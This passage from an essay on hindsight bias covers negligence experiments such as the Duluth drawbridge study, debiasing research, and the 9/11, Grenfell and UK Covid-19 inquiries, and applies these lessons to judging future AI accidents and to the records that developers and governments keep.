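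Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether the same bias affects findings of negligence. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or debris might collect under the bridge in winter and cause a flood, doing $1 million of damage to the neighbourhood. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator to raise the bridge in time. Under the Hand formula, employing the operator was worthwhile only if the chance of a flood exceeded 10% a year.

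Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. Others heard it as a trial, after a loose barge and ice had blocked the river and flooded a bakery. At the planning hearing, 6 of 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator, while at the trial, 29 of 51 (56.9%) held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge reminded about half of the jurors that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made almost no difference.

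The experiment did not fully reproduce a trial. The students each decided the case without discussing it, and the judge did not explain the plaintiff's burden of proof. Unlike a planning hearing, a trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame.

Professional judges are also susceptible to hindsight bias. In *When Being Wise After the Event Results in Injustice*, Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) compared judges who knew the outcome of a case with judges who did not. Those who knew found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. They also expected the defendant to have foreseen as much as they believed they would have, according to the extracts in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*.

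Hindsight bias is usually moderate. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more predictable than about 65% of people who don't know it do.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.60 among 890 participants. In one failure, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, although combining all their comparisons produced a small effect of 0.12. The other failure is from 2024. Both dealt with depressive symptoms and reported their results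 in almost the same words, so they may describe the same data.

The gap in the Duluth experiment was therefore unusually large, and it came from a small sample. The experiment is good evidence that hindsight can change a verdict, but not good evidence of how often it does.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

People are sometimes right to change their minds about a risk after an accident. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for not systematically considering when an outcome is useful evidence of the earlier danger.

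Suppose, with invented figures, that experts see a 90% chance that a new AI model is fairly safe, with a 1% risk of causing a serious break-in during its first year. They see a 10% chance that it is dangerous, with a 20% risk. The overall risk is

90% × 1% + 10% × 20% = 2.9%

If a break-in then occurs, the model is more likely to be the dangerous kind. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is dangerous rises from 10% to

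(10% × 20%) / 2.9% ≈ 69%

The experts' best estimate of the model's annual risk rises to about 14%, and they should use that figure when advising the developer whether to withdraw the model. But a jury deciding whether the release was careless should use 2.9%, unless reasonable testing would have shown the developer that the model was dangerous.

### What reduces the bias

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, compared several remedies for hindsight bias in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, a farmer's workers live beside a river. One year, instead of paying for temporary flood barriers, the farmer spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. In one version nothing happens, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. People who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely, and the farmer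 more negligent, than people who read the other version did.

Asking participants to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped only a little. Showing them both possible outcomes before telling them which had occurred worked better. The most effective remedy was expert testimony that the chance of a flood that year had been 5%. With this testimony, the outcome no longer significantly affected judgements of probability or negligence, although more than half of participants still put the probability above 5%.

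Even when they had the expert's figure, people wanted to punish the farmer more if the flood had happened. A jury might therefore judge an AI developer's precautions fairly and still award too much in punitive damages because the harm was severe.

Warning jurors about hindsight bias early may work better than warning them later. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) gave 132 people one of two short cases and asked how likely the defendant's behaviour was to cause injury. Half of them first read that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of things they know have happened. Their average estimate was 41.9%, compared with 56.0% for the others. Everyone knew that an injury had occurred, so the study does not show what people would have estimated without that knowledge, and the warning might have corrected the bias only partly or too much.

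The judge in Kamin and Rachlinski's study also gave a reminder before the witnesses testified, but had already described the flood, which may help explain why the reminder failed. A court could wait to tell jurors about the injury until they had decided whether the defendant was careful, but Conklin points out that they would probably guess that somebody had been hurt.

### The warnings that came to nothing

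Hindsight also affects which documents people read. Suppose officials receive 100 equally credible warnings about different AI harms, and two of them come true, each causing $300 million of damage. Acting on each warning costs $10 million. An inquiry that reads only the two accurate warnings will conclude that officials refused to spend $20 million to prevent $600 million of damage, which looks inexcusable.

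But the officials could not tell which two warnings to believe. Each had a 2% chance of coming true, so acting on one would have prevented an expected loss of $6 million. Acting on all 100 would have cost $1 billion and prevented $600 million in damage. With these odds, the precautions would have been worth taking only if each disaster cost more than $500 million.

This does not excuse the officials if they could have investigated the warnings cheaply. Suppose analysts could have examined each one for $100,000 and dismissed 80 of the 98 false ones without dismissing either of the true ones. The analysis would have cost $10 million and acting on the 20 remaining warnings $200 million, so the officials would have spent $210 million to prevent $600 million of damage. An inquiry could fairly criticise them for not investigating the warnings, even though acting on all of them would have been unreasonable.

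In practice, warnings vary in credibility, and one precaution may address many of them. For instance, restricting AI agents' access to the internet would reduce the risk of several kinds of accident. An inquiry therefore needs to see all the warnings, in enough detail to work out what officials could have done about them.

Officials can receive an enormous number of warnings. Richard Clarke, who coordinated US counterterrorism policy before the attacks of 11 September 2001, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been just one speculative theory among many. He put the number of terrorism warnings in the tens of thousands, and "probably hundreds of thousands", according to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report.

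### Whether a dated document corrects the bias

A dated document limits what witnesses can later claim to have known, but readers who know the outcome may still find the document clearer than it seemed at the time.

All participants in the Duluth experiment received the same memorandum from the city's disaster commission. It described several hazards of the new bridge, including car accidents, boat collisions and flooding, and recommended that the city consider hiring an operator in winter. The memorandum did not remove hindsight bias, since three-quarters of its readers thought the expense unjustified before the flood, but most thought the city negligent after it.

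The memorandum may even have made the bias worse, though the experiment cannot show this because nobody judged the case without it. Fischhoff's students gave more weight to facts that fitted the outcome they had read about. Similarly, someone who knows about the flood is likely to notice the passage on flooding and overlook the ones on cars and boats. People who know which harm occurred may read an AI system card's long, unranked list of risks in the same way.

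A warning quoted alone can make a later harm look foreseen, but the rest of the document can sometimes correct this impression. In August 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the attacks that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might attempt. Those words alone suggest that officials foresaw the 2001 attacks and ignored the danger. But the FAA's analysts thought such an operation unlikely because it would give bin Laden no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. Their reasoning was mistaken, but because they wrote it down, others can judge whether it was reasonable.

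Kneer and Skoczeń's results suggest that a dated probability would be especially useful. Suppose the system card in the cold-storage case had given a 5% chance of a serious break-in during the first year. That figure would make it harder for jurors to imagine that the accident had been almost certain, or for the developer to call the risk negligible. But the developer would have a reason to write down a low number, so the jury would also need the test results behind it.

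### The 9/11 Commission

Al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, mostly by flying two airliners into the World Trade Center. US officials had received many warnings about al-Qaeda, but none that described this plot. In 1995 the intelligence agencies jointly predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named Wall Street, the White House and civil aviation among the likely targets. In December 1998 President Bill Clinton received a briefing about a possible hijacking meant to free prisoners. President George W. Bush's briefing of August 2001 was titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US".

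More specific clues did not reach everyone who needed them. In August 2001 officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The director of the CIA heard about the case under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The acting director of the FBI, whose own staff were investigating Moussaoui, learned of it only on the day of the September 11 attacks.

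In its July 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission acknowledged that it was writing with "the benefit and the handicap of hindsight", and asked whether what seemed obvious by then would have meant anything to officials before the attacks. It still concluded, in the executive summary reproduced by OnTheIssues, that the most important failure "was one of imagination".

The 9/11 Commission's famous phrase "failure of imagination" is a little misleading. The Commission itself wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined", but few of the people who imagined it did much to follow it up. The Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Report Assails Failures* also notes that intelligence agencies had warned for years about terrorists using aircraft as weapons.

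The Commission's criticism of the intelligence agencies' methods is more convincing. After Pearl Harbor, the agencies had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks, in which analysts were supposed to think through how an enemy might strike, identify telltale signs, collect information about those signs and prepare defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not do this for attacks using aircraft, so nobody was systematically looking for terrorists who were learning to fly large jets. This criticism depends less on hindsight, because the agencies could have applied their usual method without knowing which plot was real.

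The Commission wrote in its preface that it had not aimed "to assign individual blame", and The Washington Times (2004) reported that the Commission did not blame Bush or Clinton for mistakes that contributed to the attacks. Bush won re-election that November. A month later Congress acted on one of the Commission's main recommendations by creating a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies.

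### The Grenfell Tower Inquiry

In June 2017 a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. The fire spread up the outside of the building through aluminium cladding panels with a highly combustible polyethylene core.

Before the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017, the British government had received much more specific warnings than US officials had before 9/11. After a cladding fire in Scotland in 1999, a parliamentary committee wrote that the authorities should take all reasonable steps to reduce the risk without waiting for a fire that killed many people. In 2001 researchers working for the government tested panels with the same kind of core as those later used at Grenfell, and the panels burned violently. The department responsible for building safety did not publish the results or ban the panels. Six people died in a fire in another London tower block in 2009, and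 in 2013 the coroner asked the minister to review the official guidance on fire safety.

Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, led the inquiry, which published its final report in September 2024. The inquiry attributed the fire to decades of failure by the government and the construction industry. It found that by 2016 the department was "well aware" of the risks of combustible cladding but "failed to act on what it knew". It also found that Arconic, which made the panels, had "deliberately concealed" how dangerous they were.

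These are findings of actual knowledge, so hindsight bias is less of a concern than in the 9/11 case. The government's own test had shown that the panels burned violently, so nobody has to guess how a reasonable official would have interpreted an obscure clue.

A better-known warning, from a residents' organisation called the Grenfell Action Group, is less useful. In November 2016 the group wrote on its blog that only a "catastrophic event" would expose the landlord's incompetence. The post was about the landlord's general neglect of safety and did not identify the cladding, though it now seems prophetic. It was a good reason to inspect the building, but it does not prove that anyone knew how the panels would behave in a fire.

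The reforms began before the inquiry had finished. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise homes in England, and a 2022 law created a new building safety regulator. In February 2025 the government accepted all 58 of the final report's recommendations, nine of them only in principle. About 900 bereaved relatives, survivors and other residents settled civil claims for around £150 million in 2023. When the final report appeared, more than seven years after the fire, prosecutors had not charged anyone over the cladding.

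### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

British officials rehearsed for a pandemic twice in 2016. Exercise Alice, in February, simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. In October, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The report on Cygnus concluded that the country's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands" of one. Health officials and other departments received these findings but had not carried out many of the recommendations when Covid-19 arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to plan for a disorderly exit from the European Union.

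Baroness Hallett, another retired judge, leads the inquiry into the pandemic. In her first report, published in July 2024, she found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She thought it was reasonable to prioritise influenza, but not to neglect other diseases almost entirely. Her reasoning resembles the kind-of-harm rule. Officials could not have predicted this particular virus, but SARS and MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could cause deadly outbreaks.

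The second report, in November 2025, covers ministers' decisions during the pandemic. Hallett described their response as "too little, too late". She called February 2020 "a lost month" because the danger should have been clear by the end of January. She also cited modelling that suggested locking down a week earlier, on 16 March, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave.

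The estimate of 23,000 deaths attracted the most attention. It is evidence of the harm the delay caused, but it does little to show that ministers could have foreseen that harm, because the modellers used data that ministers did not have on 16 March. Judging whether the delay was reasonable requires looking at what scientists were telling the government at the time.

Hallett recommended that all four nations of the UK hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years, and the government ran a large one in autumn 2025. Boris Johnson could not lose his post over either report, because he had resigned as prime minister in 2022. His health secretary, Matt Hancock, had left in 2021 because he broke social distancing guidance, not because the country was poorly prepared.

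An inquiry can also encourage people to prepare for a repeat of the disaster it investigated. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that, in the extreme, seeing the past as unsurprising could lead to many surprises in the future. Britain's influenza plans were of limited use against Covid-19, and plans for a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion might be just as limited against the next serious AI accident.

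### What inquiries and courts can each do

Inquiries can investigate officials whom nobody could successfully sue, because they do not need a plaintiff, a duty of care or an exception to government immunity. They can also criticise a failure without proving that it caused the harm. The 9/11 Commission admitted that it could not know whether any step would have defeated the plot. Clarke told it that his own policy advice would not have prevented the attacks, even if the government had followed it immediately. Those admissions would have badly damaged a negligence claim, but the Commission still recommended reforms.

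An inquiry can also collect the warnings that turned out to be wrong. The 9/11 Commission reviewed over 2.5 million pages of records and interviewed more than 1,200 people. In a lawsuit, if two out of 100 warnings were accurate, the plaintiff's lawyers would naturally show the jury those two. The defendant would have to produce the other 98, which would be difficult for a developer that had not kept them.

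Under the Inquiries Act 2005, British inquiries, unlike courts, cannot decide civil or criminal liability, although they may find facts that make it obvious. They also cannot award compensation, and the government may reject their recommendations. Setting up an inquiry may also let a minister avoid difficult questions for several years, which fits Hood's account of blame avoidance.

A court has to apply a known legal test, and the losing side can usually appeal if the judge misapplies it. An inquiry can say that officials "should have known" about a danger without defining how likely it had to be before they should have acted. This freedom is useful when the legal rules are too narrow, but it also makes hindsight more likely to bias the inquiry's findings.

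A public inquiry and a criminal investigation can interfere with each other. At the Grenfell inquiry, the attorney general promised witnesses that prosecutors would not use their oral evidence against them. This encouraged people to speak, but the police had to build their cases without that evidence.

If an AI agent caused a much larger disaster than the loss of one warehouse of vaccines, the public would probably need both an inquiry and legal claims. An inquiry could explain why the developer, its auditors and the government had all missed the danger or accepted it, but the victims would still have to sue or reach a settlement to be paid.

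### The records that AI developers and governments would need

A fair judgement in 2030 will depend partly on what developers and officials write down now. For each serious warning, they could record when it arrived, who read it, how likely they thought the harm was, what precautions they considered, and why they did or did not act. These records should include the warnings they dismissed, because otherwise nobody will be able to reconstruct the choice they faced.

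Numerical estimates would let outsiders check a developer's judgement over time. If a developer gave each of 200 separate risks a 5% chance of occurring within a year, about ten should have occurred by the end of it. If 40 did, the developer was far too optimistic, and a jury could give less weight to the developer's estimate in the case being tried. Developers should also record how many tasks their agents completed without trouble.

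Who received a warning can matter as much as its wording. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, some OpenAI employees knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not. A log showing only that "OpenAI" had been informed would omit that distinction, which is the most important fact about the failure.

Governments need similar records of the confidential reports they receive from developers and of the advice that officials then give to ministers. They must also keep informal messages. During the Covid-19 inquiry, technicians could not recover about 5,000 WhatsApp messages from Boris Johnson's old phone, covering the first months of the pandemic. The government had earlier lost a court case in which it tried to avoid giving the inquiry unedited messages.

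California requires developers to keep the full versions of their published safety documents for five years, which may be too short. Sixteen years passed between the British government's cladding test and the Grenfell fire. An independent body could hold dated copies for longer, so that nobody could alter them after an accident or lose them when a company closed. Some companies will probably keep such records only if the law requires it.

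Developers could also use the method of the Duluth experiment before anything goes wrong. They could give outside reviewers the test results, the proposed precautions and the costs, and ask whether they would release the model. These reviewers could not have hindsight bias, because nothing would have happened yet. If most of them objected and a jury later agreed with them, the developer would find it hard to attribute the verdict to hindsight.
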